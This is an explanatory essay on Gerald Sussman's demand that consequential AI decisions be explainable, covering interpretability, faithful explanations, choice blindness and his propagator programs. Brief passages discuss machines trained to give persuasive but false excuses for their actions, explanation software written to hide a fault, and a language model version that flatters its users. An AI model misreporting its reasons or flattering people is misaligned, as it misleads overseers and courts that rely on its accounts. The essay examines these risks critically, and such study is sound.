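# Gerald Sussman's critique of opaque machine learning, and whether AI that makes consequential decisions must be understandable

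## Learned systems and what it means to understand one

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers build a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. Lenders use such programs to decide who gets credit, hospitals use them to read scans, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. These decisions are consequential because they can seriously affect someone's health, liberty, money or safety. Many of the programs are also opaque, meaning that people cannot trace a result to reasons they can follow, even with full access to the program. Gerald Jay Sussman, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), objects to leaving consequential decisions to opaque systems and wants software that can account for what it does. His opponents hold that a system needs no explanation once it has passed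 enough tests. Both sides rely on the word "understand", which has several meanings, and on some facts about how training works.

Sussman has worked on artificial intelligence at MIT since 1964, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Innovations in Education* (2024). He received his doctorate in mathematics there in 1973 and joined the faculty the same year. In 1975 he and his student Guy Steele invented Scheme, a programming language with very few rules. He and Harold Abelson (with Julie Sussman) published the textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs* in 1985, according to the publication list at his laboratory, MIT CSAIL. He still complains that elaborate languages "hide the ideas in their programs, rather than expose them". The speaker's biography for his 2011 talk *We Really Don't Know How to Compute!* lists among his contributions to the field "dependency-based explanation",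 which means explaining a result by the facts it depends on.

### How engineers train a model

Take a lender with a written rule. A clerk multiplies the applicant's yearly income, in thousands, by 0.5, takes off 10 for each missed payment, and approves the loan if the score comes to 15 or more:

score = 0.5 × income − 10 × missed payments

An applicant with an income of 40,000 and two missed payments scores 20 − 20 = 0, and the lender refuses her. Anyone can work out by hand what would have changed the decision. With no missed payments, she would have scored 20 and got the loan. With one, she would have scored 10, which is still too low. With both, she would need an income of 70,000. One missed payment lowers the score as much as a 20,000 drop in income, and the lender and the applicant can argue about whether that weighting is justified.

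In machine learning, a training program chooses numbers like the 0.5 and the 10 from past cases. The lender gathers the records of earlier borrowers and notes whether each one repaid or defaulted. The model is the formula with its numbers left open, and engineers call those adjustable numbers weights. Suppose training starts with weights of 0.5 for income and −5 for missed payments. A past borrower with an income of 60 and two missed payments then scores 30 − 10 = 20, so the model would have approved her, but the records show that she defaulted. Changing the second weight to −10 lowers her score to 10 and corrects the mistake, but it may also make the model refuse somebody who did repay.

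For this reason the training program does not chase single cases. It computes a measure of error over many borrowers at once, works out for each weight whether the error would rise or fall if that weight went up a little, and moves the weight the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

The slope is the rate at which the error rises as the weight rises. It exists only if the error changes smoothly, so engineers usually have the model predict a probability of repayment and measure how far off it was, rather than count right and wrong answers. The program repeats the step, often many thousands of times, until the error stops falling. Researchers call this supervised learning, and *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) describes it as the method behind most automated decisions in practical use.

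A low error on the training examples proves little, because a model with enough weights can memorise them. Engineers therefore keep some examples out of training. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) trained small networks to sort photographs from a public collection into ten categories, such as frogs and airplanes. He used 45,000 photographs to adjust the weights, 5,000 to choose which version of the network to keep, and 10,000 only for the final test. One network labelled 82.36% of the test photographs correctly, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing. This percentage is the network's held-out accuracy, which measures how often a model is right on data kept out of its training.

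Held-out accuracy measures performance on cases from the same source as the training cases. In an example of Lipton's, the only orange objects in a set of pictures are basketballs. A classifier that labels everything orange a basketball can then score very well, even on the held-out pictures, and nobody will notice the problem until it is given a picture of something else orange, such as a pumpkin. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was tested on and the cases it is used on. In lending, borrowers can cause such a shift by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which improves their debt ratio. A lender whose model gives better scores for a low ratio may soon get applicants who look better than earlier borrowers did but repay no better.

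### From two weights to millions

A clerk could have written the loan rule, but for many other tasks nobody knows how to write a good one. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) measured how far a written solution can fall short of a learned one. They asked GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, to set the weights of a network that reads handwritten digits, with no images and no training. Astra used detectors for strokes, loops and bars, much as a person might. Its networks got 50% of the test images right on average and recognised only about a fifth of the 9s. A simple program that compares each image with the average picture of each digit got 82%, and a network of the same shape, trained on 60,000 images, got 97%. The improvement came from the images. Nobody had to specify what distinguishes a 9 from other digits, and nobody could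 read this from the network after training.

Such a neural network consists of many small formulas like the lender's, called units, stacked in layers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the brightness of each of the image's 784 dots by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total on if it is above zero. Units in the next layer do the same with those totals. The last layer produces ten scores, one per digit, and the digit with the highest score is the network's answer. The network has only about 26,000 weights, whereas language models have billions, according to a November 2025 MIT News article.

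A network does the same kind of arithmetic as the clerk, but its separate numbers no longer have clear meanings. The 10 in the loan formula is how much a missed payment counts against an applicant, whereas the effect of a weight in the middle of a network depends on thousands of other weights. The network also has no fixed rate for weighing missed payments against income. Because its units switch on and off, a missed payment may hurt one applicant as much as a 20,000 drop in income, make no difference to another, and even help a third. The essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* gives a further reason the numbers are hard to interpret, which researchers call superposition. A network represents more concepts than it has room to keep apart, so each concept is spread over many units and each unit helps represent many concepts. The essay argues that this problem can be solved because the concepts overlap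 without being lost, and it points to methods that have begun to separate them.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that engineers can write fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, and can teach students to understand that code. After training, the engineers have a record of every weight and operation in the network, but they still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording propose that some knowledge cannot be condensed into a short explanation. Tic-tac-toe can be played in 255,168 different ways, but a player needs only three rules to never lose. Nobody has found a short list of rules for Go, and any such list would leave out rules that still matter a good deal. If a task is like Go, a brief account of a network that does it well will be wrong in many places, and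 an exact account will be about as long as the network. This is a conjecture, and they allow that someone may yet find a language that makes trained networks readable.

Size alone does not make a network hard to understand, however. Goworek and colleagues also examined a network that Astra had written for the arcade game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to meet a ball. Given the network's 20,486 weights and the rules of the game, two language models each translated it into an ordinary program without being able to run it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. A few units track the ball and predict where it will land, others move the paddle there, and the bricks do not affect the network's moves. Astra had started with a plan and left almost all the weights at zero, whereas the usual training on the same game gives nearly every weight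 some small value without anyone writing down a plan.

Language models have more trouble with weights that come from training. Ahmed gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of networks with about 125,000 weights each, as plain text and without tools. It correctly worked out that one network had stopped training after about three steps. But it mistook a network that sorts satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one that sorts animal photographs, and it labelled an output "frog" when that output depended on a feature responding mostly to trees. Most of these were single trials. Scale also seems to matter. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports Liu and Yang's finding that Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) summarises the MIT experiments that began this line of work,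 in which Astra had to identify, from 270 million weights, the version of a language model that flatters its users. It failed all four times, but succeeded once it had a tool for inspecting the model's internal attention patterns.

The broadest test so far is more encouraging and shows more clearly where the difficulty lies. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) let Astra write and run programs to analyze small networks. It passed all 448 tests in which the weights alone determine the answer. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved networks with learned weights, and 228 of those also depended on how the network behaves on real data that Astra had not seen. Astra still passed about two thirds of the tests that depended on unseen data, so learned weights are not completely opaque. "Which applicants will this network refuse?"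 is the harder kind of question, because the answer depends on who applies as well as on the weights.

### Opacity, secrecy and complexity

People call a system a "black box" for several reasons, and the remedies differ. One reason is secrecy. If the lender hid its two-weight formula, the applicant would not know why she was refused, but the lender would know exactly, and a court could make the lender tell her. Another reason is lack of training. If the lender published the formula as computer code and she could not read it, a friend who programs could explain it in five minutes.

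Complexity is harder to deal with, but work can overcome it. A benefits office's rulebook may run to thousands of pages of exceptions, and an official may need a week to find out why a claim failed, but the official will find a clause that someone wrote for a purpose. Astra's Breakout network is complex in this sense. A system is opaque if experts who have everything the owner can disclose, and plenty of time, still cannot find reasons they can follow. Publishing the weights of a large trained network does little for a refused applicant, who would receive a very long file of numbers.

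These conditions often occur together, since a lender can keep an opaque network secret. The border between complexity and opacity also depends on the tools available. If methods for reading learned weights keep improving, a network that is opaque today may become merely laborious to read.

### Four senses of "understanding"

Lipton complained that researchers kept announcing "interpretable" models without saying what they meant. He separates two broad ideas, transparency and post hoc explanation. Transparency, or how the model works, has three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and weights in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if one can prove things about its training, for instance that it will always settle on a single solution.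 A post hoc explanation accounts for a result after the fact, and may be useful without showing how the model works.

The loan formula is plainly simulatable and decomposable, but Lipton warns that people can easily misinterpret the weights even in a formula this simple. In a weighted formula for the risk of flu, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the formula also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

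Lipton's terms classify models and explanations. In a dispute over a consequential decision it is more useful to ask what a person wants to be able to do, and there are at least four possibilities:

- follow the mechanism, step by step, from the input to the result;
- predict what the system will do with a new case;
- know the reasons for one decision, meaning the facts that produced it and the changes that would have reversed it;
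- judge whether those reasons are good ones.

The first three are easy to get from the loan formula, but the fourth is not there. The applicant can learn from the formula that she was refused because of two missed payments. Whether payments she missed while in hospital should count against her is a question about lending, which she cannot answer by studying the formula. Still, she cannot raise that question until she knows that the missed payments decided the outcome. Lipton makes the same connection when he says that an applicant who learns the premise of a refusal can contest it.

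A decision tree is a model that applies a series of yes-or-no questions ("Is income above 35?") until it reaches an outcome. A tree with 10,000 branches, each ending in an approval or a refusal, contains 9,999 questions. If the tree is well balanced, no applicant faces more than 14 of them, because 14 yes-or-no answers can separate 16,384 cases. A person can trace one application in a minute but cannot keep the whole tree in mind. Lipton suggested that simulatability may need two versions, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed to produce a single result. He also observed that a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

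The same person can predict any outcome by following the questions, but only with the tree in front of her. Tracing one applicant's path tells her little about the next applicant's, which may branch off at the second question. A path lists up to 14 true facts about the applicant, but some of them may have made no difference to the decision, because both answers to a question led to refusal. To find out which facts mattered, she has to follow the other paths too. She can then judge the reasons one at a time, although "income above 35.2" may have no rationale except that it fitted the lender's records. Judging the whole tree at a minute a path would take her about 167 hours, or a month of office work. Since she could do this, the tree is complex rather than opaque.

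The result is almost the reverse for a human expert. The philosopher Michael Polanyi pointed out that we can pick a familiar face out of a crowd of thousands but usually cannot say how. Suppose a woman is extremely good at this. Nobody, including her, can follow the mechanism; as Lipton writes, "humans exhibit none of these forms of transparency". But her performance is easy to predict. Her friends know that she will recognise them tomorrow, and a researcher could measure her accuracy with a few hundred photographs, just as Ahmed measured that of his networks.

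If someone asks for her reasons, she may mention the eyebrows. But, as Lipton says, people may decide by one process and explain by another, so the eyebrows may have played no part in her decision. That leaves little to judge except her record and the conditions that day: the light, the distance, and how long she looked. This is enough at a party. It may not be enough if she is identifying a suspect for the police, and a lawyer will want to ask whether she could tell the man from his brother.

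## Sussman's argument, premise by premise

Sussman wants people to be able to question a machine as a lawyer would question a witness. He has made the case mostly in talks and conversation, and some sources are closer to his own words than others.

### What he said, and who wrote it down

In a 2015 blog post, *A conversation with Sussman on AI and asynchronous programming*, Christine Lemmer-Webber describes talking with Sussman at the Free Software Foundation's thirtieth anniversary party. She wrote the conversation down from memory a couple of weeks later and warns that the quotations are not exact. As she remembers it, he said that most AI research did not interest him because the finished system ran as a black box. "I want software that's accountable," he told her. When she asked what that meant, he said a program should tell him why it did what it did, what it had expected to happen,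 and what happened instead.

Suppose a car brakes hard with nothing ahead of it, and the car behind runs into it. The kind of explanation Sussman wants might be that the radar had signalled an object 20 metres ahead and the car had calculated that it would stop just short of it, but no object was there. An engineer with this explanation would check the radar before the brakes, and the driver behind could use it in an insurance claim.

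Sussman makes his argument in the abstract of *What, me worry? or Should We Fear Intelligent Machines?*, a talk he gave in 2018 at Clojure SYNC, a programmers' conference in New Orleans. He writes that autonomous agents must be able to account for what they decide and do, in "stories that can be understood by other intelligent agents", including humans. He says people must be able to hold these agents accountable in adversarial proceedings, such as trials, where each side attacks the other's account. The agents must also be "corrigible", and everyone must be free to examine their software and, if necessary, modify it. Sussman seems to use "corrigible" to mean that people can correct an agent's behaviour, since he goes on to discuss the ability to "explain and modify" it. In writing on AI safety, the word often describes a system that does not resist its operators when they try to correct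 it or shut it down.

He opens the same abstract by calling fears that AI will threaten humanity's existence "a bit overblown". The only reason he gives there is that he knows something about AI. He worries instead that a powerful technology is spreading quickly into ordinary use, which he regards as mainly a social, political and economic problem with some technical challenges. His argument therefore applies even to a program that refuses loans, and does not depend on machines becoming cleverer than people.

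The abstract supports most of what Lemmer-Webber remembered, including the demand for explanations and the link to free software. Her memory is the only source for the comparison of expected and actual results, Sussman's wish to take an AI to court, and his reply about brains. Sussman also gave an undated podcast interview to MIT CSAIL Alliances, his laboratory's programme for companies, but he talked mainly about why software breaks and how to write it so that people can read it. None of these sources mentions language models, and there appears to be no published statement of his about them. This gap matters because Sussman was complaining about systems that didn't explain what they did, whereas a language model will readily produce an explanation for anything it has done.

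### The argument in steps

Sussman has not set out his case as a formal argument. Pieced together from his remarks and from the work of his students and colleagues, it goes roughly like this:

1. Machines make consequential decisions, and some of these will do harm, however thoroughly engineers test the machines first.
2. When a machine does harm, people need to find out why it acted, judge whether its reasons were good, and correct whatever was at fault.
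3. They can do so only if the machine gives an account of its reasons that they can follow and an opponent can challenge.
4. The account must be faithful, which means that it correctly reports what produced the act.
5. Opaque systems cannot give such an account.
6. Therefore people should not leave consequential decisions to opaque systems.

The claim that testing will miss some harms concerns prediction, one of the four senses of understanding. In *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (2020), a doctoral thesis that Sussman supervised with his MIT colleague Lalana Kagal, Leilani Gilpin argues that nobody can test for every way a machine might fail. Her example is a pedestrian who looks both ways before crossing and is then hit by a meteorite, but that risk is too small for anyone to redesign a crossing. Ribbonfarm's 2018 blog essay *Justifiable AI* has a better example. Volvo had developed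 its collision-avoidance software around moose, deer and other northern animals. The software misjudged kangaroos because an animal in mid-jump looked farther away than it was. Kangaroos are common in Australia, so this was an ordinary case of distribution shift.

Knowing why a machine made a particular decision and judging whether the reasons were good are two other kinds of understanding. Correcting the fault again requires prediction, because an engineer who changes a program has to know what else the change will affect.

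In *The Car Can Explain!*, an undated description of their research project, Sussman and Kagal ask for explanations simple enough for a distracted driver, with rigorous detail behind them for legal and technical use. The driver needs only the reasons, not the mechanism that led from input to result. But some expert must be able to follow enough of that mechanism to confirm that the reasons given were the real ones. Sussman's argument therefore needs all four senses of understanding, though not all in the same person.

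Sussman's argument depends on a premise he doesn't state, at least in these sources: an account must be faithful, meaning that it gives the real reasons for the decision. Without this premise the argument fails, because a false account can be easy to follow. For example, an applicant who was refused because of her postcode, but was told the reason was two missed payments, could pay on time for a year and be refused again.

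The claim that opaque systems cannot give such an account is true almost by definition. It is less clear which systems are opaque, since a system that learns from data is not necessarily so. Researchers at MIT built CW-Net, which adds a layer of recognisable concepts to the software that plans a self-driving car's path. According to The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the main version feeds this layer's outputs into the stage that scores possible paths, so the concepts contribute to the decision. MIT AeroAstro reports that in tests on a private track, the explanations helped safety drivers predict more accurately what the car would do. This is evidence that the explanations aid prediction, but it is harder to establish whether the concepts could adequately account for a particular crash, because other learned parts of the software still determine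 when each concept applies.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. An opaque program might find tumours that doctors and readable programs miss, and a patient might reasonably care more about having a tumour found than about having the diagnosis explained. To reach his conclusion, Sussman would need a further premise, that being able to question a machine is worth more than what people lose by giving up opaque systems, and he does not argue for it. In the podcast interview he says that the standard should depend on the stakes. He thinks nobody would notice if one Google search in a hundred gave a bad answer, whereas financial programs have to be right for legal reasons and have auditors to check them. But he is talking there about errors, and does not say how many extra errors people should accept in exchange for an explanation.

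### Safety, justice and good engineering

Part of the argument is about safety. If people can find out why a machine failed, they can prevent the same failure from happening again, and fewer people will be harmed. This prediction could be wrong. If self-driving cars that explained their decisions crashed twice as often as opaque ones, anyone who cared only about safety would choose the opaque cars.

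Sussman's point about adversarial proceedings is an argument about justice. Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses 1,000 of 100,000 applicants. The lender treated the other 99,000 correctly, but the 1,000 still want to know what counted against them and to dispute it. On this view, the lender owes them reasons even if no rival model makes fewer mistakes. A better test score cannot refute that claim, though someone may argue that a lower error rate matters more than giving reasons.

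Sussman has the most to say about engineering. In the interview, he describes bugs as a necessary part of building anything complicated. The engineer starts with an approximate plan, tries it, and fixes the parts that do not fit together. He therefore objects to requiring programmers to prove every part of a program correct, because they would write the narrowest program they could prove things about, and it would break as soon as the problem changed. He makes exceptions for small, critical parts such as memory management. He wants software that people can repair and extend for decades, and they have to be able to read it to repair it. A program's report of what it expected and what happened instead gives them the information they need to look for a bug.

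Engineers can repair an opaque network too, by training it further on the cases it got wrong, but the new weights may change its answers in other cases. The lender can work out whom a change to the loan formula will affect, but with a large network it has to rerun the tests and hope they include the people affected. In a 2018 talk, published in *Software Governance and Automobiles*, Gilpin takes the stricter position that engineers should correct or disable any part of a car that gives an inadequate explanation.

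### Taking the AI to court

Sussman told Lemmer-Webber that if a self-driving car drove off the road, he would want to know why. He could sue the developer, he said, but "I would much rather take the AI to court". At first she thought this was science fiction.

Her post does not record his reason, but how engineers build learned systems suggests one. The person who wrote the two-weight loan formula can justify both weights. The developer of a trained network can testify about the data she chose, the tests she ran and the decision to release it. But if a lawyer asks why the car swerved at 4.15 that afternoon, she can only investigate like anybody else, because any evidence about that moment is in the car.

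Sussman's argument treats the AI more as a witness than a defendant. A car cannot pay damages or fear prison, and the law currently holds people and companies liable instead. Sussman's idea does not require that to change, since a lawyer could use the car's account as evidence against its manufacturer. Gilpin's thesis supports this reading. She writes that courts investigate bad behaviour after the event and depend on stories about what happened and explanations from the accused, which complex machines cannot provide "without substantial effort". She wants a machine to produce a tree of arguments, so that a lawyer could ask what supports each claim and what would have changed the outcome. Sussman and Kagal add that when a person and a machine share the driving, the explanation must also cover the person's part in the accident.

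A fatal accident in March 2018 shows how much of this investigators can already do. An Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. In a talk soon afterwards, Gilpin listed the distracted safety driver, the pedestrian and the car as possible culprits, and complained that nobody had the data to decide between them. The facts were clearer by the time she finished her thesis. The laser sensor had detected a moving object. The vision system kept changing how it labelled the object, with labels including vehicle, bicycle and unknown, and the software that combined the two sources had ignored the object.

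That explanation is good because it identifies a fault that engineers can fix and a design decision that somebody at the company can be asked about. But investigators reached it without an explanation from the car. Official investigators will spend months on a death, but nobody will spend months on a refused loan, let alone on ten thousand of them. A machine that recorded the reasons for its own decisions would make the most difference in cases like these.

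The Ribbonfarm essay argues against machine testimony. Its author writes that human testimony is already unreliable, and that training machines to testify may mean "optimizing for convincing excuses". He also argues that an explanation of everything an AI does, if people could follow it, would itself be a simpler version of the program, so nobody would need the original. He would rather ask the designers why they trust their system. He also suggests having several systems, built differently and trained on different data, vote on each decision.

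The paradox affects only explanations of a whole system. Sussman wants an explanation of a single act, which can be far shorter, just as one applicant's path is only a small part of a decision tree. Voting does reduce errors if the systems fail independently. If three such systems are each wrong 1% of the time, the majority will be wrong in about 3 cases in 10,000. But three systems trained only on moose may all misjudge the same kangaroo, and the essay's author himself has doubts about how different such systems can be. A refused applicant also can't learn from a unanimous vote what to dispute.

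The worry about excuses is harder to answer. A manufacturer that keeps whichever explanation program wins the most lawsuits is selecting for persuasive explanations, whether or not they are true. Cross-examination helps only if the other side has independent evidence to check the machine's account against.

### Why he wants the software to be free

Sussman said at the party, "Software freedom is a requirement for the system I'm talking about!" Lemmer-Webber was pleased, though she admits she did not fully understand him. Free software is software that anyone may run, study, change and share. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, was working for Sussman when he wrote the original Emacs, a text editor that Sussman still holds up as a model. Emacs is more than 40 years old, and Sussman guesses that 10,000 people have contributed to it.

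The lawyer Eben Moglen, introducing Gilpin's 2018 talk, said that the right to read a program's source code had been a good idea but was losing its relevance. He suggested that its modern equivalent is being able to ask an autonomous system what it is doing. In *Do We Really Want Explainable AI?*, the Berkeley computer scientist Edward Lee gives a supporting example. A bank could send each loan applicant a file of several gigabytes recording every arithmetic operation behind the decision. This might satisfy a badly written regulation, but the applicant still couldn't tell whether the decision was justified.

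Sussman asks for both the explanation and the code because, according to his abstract, people will not have confidence in the explanations unless they can examine the underlying software. The program that produces a car's explanation is also software, and its owner may have a large financial stake in what it reports. A manufacturer could write it to leave out a sensor fault. Outsiders who can read the code can check whether the explanation draws on the same records the car used to steer.

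This works well for programs that people wrote but less well for trained networks, because publishing everything about a network would end the secrecy without making the network easier to understand.

Sussman's demand for open code is also broader than accountability requires. A court could give an injured person what she needs by ordering the manufacturer to show its code to her experts in confidence. To justify opening the code to everyone, Sussman has to rely on his engineering argument, that many readers will find faults before anybody gets hurt and will be able to fix them. But a car owner who is free to change the braking software could also ruin it, and after a crash the court would first have to establish whose version was running.

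### Brains are opaque too

Someone at the party asked Sussman how a system as capable as the ones he described could avoid being a black box. Sussman replied, "How am I talking to you right now?" He conceded that the running program is a black box, and added, "So is your brain." But he said that a person can still explain the reasoning behind an act, and that being able to inspect a system's reasoning in the same way "is all you have".

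Sussman concedes a lot by accepting brains, because a machine may then also have parts that no one understands, as long as it can give its reasons at a higher level. The objection that brains are opaque too was common at the time. In a 2018 article, the investor Vijay Pande argued that AI is no more of a black box than human intelligence is, and that since we trust people we need not fear machines. In *Fear the Black Box*, Robin Berjon answers that a doctor doesn't have to report which neurons fired, but must be able to retrace her diagnosis in steps that a colleague could reproduce, so that the colleague can find the mistake if she is wrong. When a learned system produces a surprising diagnosis, it can be hard to tell whether it is "a flash of genius or a bug". Berjon allows that some opaque systems may still be worth using after trials as thorough as those for new drugs.

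Kortz and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *AI is more powerful than ever. How do we hold it accountable?*, also argue that a person can explain her thinking to an outsider, but an AI may not be able to unless its builders design it to. They call for programs that can explain their thoughts "as a human could".

### When people get their own reasons wrong

But human explanations may be a poor model. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence, including several experiments of their own, that people often do not know why they did something. In one experiment, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet none mentioned position as a reason. When the experimenters asked whether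 position might have affected the choice, nearly all the shoppers said no.

In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then named examples of various products. Those who had learned the pair "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across all the word pairs, memorising them doubled the rate of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had thought of Tide, students said that it was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it, and they hardly ever mentioned the words. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people in such cases infer the causes of their behaviour from common beliefs about what usually makes people act that way, rather than observing those causes. An outsider who has only heard about the situation tends to guess the same reasons.

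The stocking study is weaker evidence than it looks. Ben Newell and David Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), point out that shoppers probably examined the pairs from left to right and compared each with the best so far. A slight preference for the latest pair would then make the rightmost pair the most popular, and a shopper who denied choosing by position would be partly right.

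Later experiments avoid this difficulty by changing the choice itself. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. On 3 of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at once in about 13% of these trials, and the figure was no higher than 26% even counting suspicions they voiced later. The others explained a choice they had not made, and some cited a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

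Judgments about faces matter little to most people, so Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) tested moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people how far they agreed with a list of statements, used a trick with the paper to reverse the meaning of two of them, and then asked the participants to explain their answers. About 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

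These people were sincere, and their reasons were easy to follow. A machine that explained itself only as well as they did would fit Kortz and Doshi-Velez's phrase and still give a court false evidence. The experiments do not prove that people usually misreport their reasons, because the researchers looked for situations in which they would. Someone who has just worked through a tax form can generally say how she reached the total. But a person who is wrong about her reasons often feels no different from one who is right, so her confidence does not show whether her account is accurate.

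This is less of a problem for Berjon's example of the doctor than for Sussman's reply. Even if the doctor settled on pneumonia the moment the patient walked in, and thought of the X-ray and the fever afterwards, her colleagues can still check whether the X-ray supports her diagnosis. Gilpin's thesis distinguishes a justification, which describes whether something is reasonable, from an explanation, which also gives the causes. A justification may be enough to decide how to treat this patient, but it doesn't show why the doctor misses pneumonia in other patients, or tell a refused applicant what to change.

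Sussman's best answer is to stop relying on the comparison with people. A shopper has to reconstruct her reasons from memory, but engineers can build a machine that records its reasons as it works, as Sussman's own propagator programs do. The record can include the machine's prediction, fixed before anyone knows the result so that no one can tailor it to fit. The choice blindness experiments show why such records matter. The researchers knew the explanations were false only because they had recorded which photograph each person really chose.

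Engineers can also run a machine again. If the car's account gives a radar signal as the reason for the sudden braking, they can replay the recorded drive with that signal removed. If the simulated car still brakes, the signal was not necessary for the braking, and the account is at best incomplete. Nobody can put a shopper back in front of the same stockings, in the same state of mind, with the order changed. But the injured driver's experts need a working copy of the car's software and the car's records from that day to run this test, and a manufacturer with something to lose is unlikely to volunteer them.

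## Programs that record the reasons for their results

Programs have recorded the reasons for their results since the 1970s, when researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, which advised doctors on antibiotics for patients with blood infections. It was an expert system, a program that applies rules its builders have collected from specialists. When MYCIN asked for a test result, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule that required it. Each further WHY showed the next step up the chain of reasoning, ending at the goal of the whole consultation. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues give a practical reason for this feature: both experts and people seeking advice are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions.

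MYCIN's developers reused its explanations for teaching and were surprised by how little they helped students. The program could cite a rule but not the reason for it. Suppose a rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for young children. The reason is that the drug stains growing teeth, but the rule works without that fact, so a programmer may never enter it. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that rules linking symptoms to diagnoses condense a model of the disease, and that only the model can justify them. The loan formula likewise doesn't include a reason for taking off 10 points for a missed payment.

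At MIT, Sussman and Richard Stallman wrote a program that analysed electronic circuits. Given 5 volts across a 100-ohm resistor, such a program deduces a current of 0.05 amps and records that it used the voltage, the resistance and Ohm's law. An engineer could look up these records. The program also needed them because it sometimes had to guess, for instance, whether a transistor was on or off. If its guesses led to a contradiction, it used the records to find the guesses responsible and changed one of those, instead of simply undoing its latest guess. *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (Doyle, 1978) described a general tool for keeping such records. A truth maintenance system stores each conclusion with the assumptions behind it, so that a user can withdraw an assumption and see which conclusions still hold.

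### Cells, propagators and merging

Sussman later helped build a style of programming around such records. In *The Art of the Propagator*, Radul and Sussman (2009) describe programs made of cells and propagators. A cell stores what the program has worked out about one quantity, such as the height of a building. A propagator is a small independent program that monitors some cells and adds what it can deduce from them to another cell.

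A spreadsheet works in a similar way, except that each of its cells gets its value from a single formula. Any number of propagators can add to the same cell, so the cell has to merge what they send. If the cell holds a plain number such as 5, it will accept another 5, but a 6 stops the program with an error. Radul and Sussman therefore let cells hold partial information, such as a range. A cell that contains "between 40 and 50" and receives "between 45 and 60" keeps the overlap, 45 to 50.

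In *Revised Report on the Propagator Model*, Radul and Sussman require that merging give the same result regardless of the order in which contributions arrive, how the program groups them, or whether the same one arrives twice. A programmer can then add a new way of working something out without changing the old ones, and can later tell the program to ignore it if it works badly. This is Sussman's most concrete proposal for making software that people can repair and extend for decades.

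### Measuring a building with a barometer

Radul and Sussman's main example is a well-known puzzle: how to find the height of a building with a barometer. One way is to compare shadows. The barometer is between 0.30 and 0.32 metres tall and casts a shadow of 0.36 to 0.37 metres, while the building's shadow measures 54.9 to 55.1 metres. Height and shadow are in the same proportion for both, so:

building's height = building's shadow × barometer's height ÷ barometer's shadow

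The lowest height these measurements allow is 54.9 × 0.30 ÷ 0.37 = 44.514 metres, and the highest is 55.1 × 0.32 ÷ 0.36 = 48.978 metres. The cell for the building's height stores this range with the label "shadows". The label is the range's provenance, a record of where it came from.

Another way is to drop the barometer off the roof and time its fall:

height = ½ × g × time²

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, between 9.789 and 9.832 metres per second squared. A fall of 2.9 to 3.1 seconds gives a height of 41.163 to 47.243 metres. The cell keeps the overlap between this range and the one from the shadows, which is 44.514 to 47.243 metres. It records both sources, because the lower limit comes from the shadows and the upper limit from the fall.

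A careless timing of 2.9 to 3.3 seconds would have put the upper limit above 53 metres, but the shadow measurement had already ruled out anything over 48.978, so the answer would not change and the cell would still list only the shadow measurement as its reason. The propagators can also run the formulas backwards. If the building is at least 44.514 metres tall, the barometer must have taken at least 3.0091 seconds to fall, so the program narrows the original timing range as well.

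Radul and Sussman put a truth maintenance system in each cell so that a user can withdraw a source. The cell then keeps several answers, each with the sources it depends on, and gives the most precise one that relies only on sources the user currently trusts. If she withdraws the timed fall, the estimated height goes back to between 44.514 and 48.978 metres. If she restores the fall and withdraws the shadows, the estimate becomes 41.163 to 47.243 metres.

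Next they offer the building's superintendent a barometer in return for the exact height, and she tells them it is 45 metres. The program's answer becomes 45, with her as the only source. Then they suppose that someone has measured the air pressure on the ground and on the roof and calculated a height of 46 to 50 metres. The program reports a contradiction and names two sources, the superintendent and the pressure reading. It leaves out the shadow and fall measurements, which are compatible with either figure.

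The program does not determine which source is wrong, so the user must choose which to drop. If she drops the superintendent's figure, the height is 46 to 47.243 metres, based on the pressure and the fall. If she drops the pressure reading, it is 45 metres again. Until she chooses, the program draws no further conclusions from the contradictory set, but she can still see what it had already deduced about the barometer. A court could use a record like this to see which two accounts cannot both be true, and ask for more evidence about only those two.

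### What the records cost

Radul and Sussman say that storing a simple list of sources increases the memory a program needs by no more than a constant factor. Storing how the program derived each value takes more memory, but gives a fuller explanation and makes mistakes easier to find.

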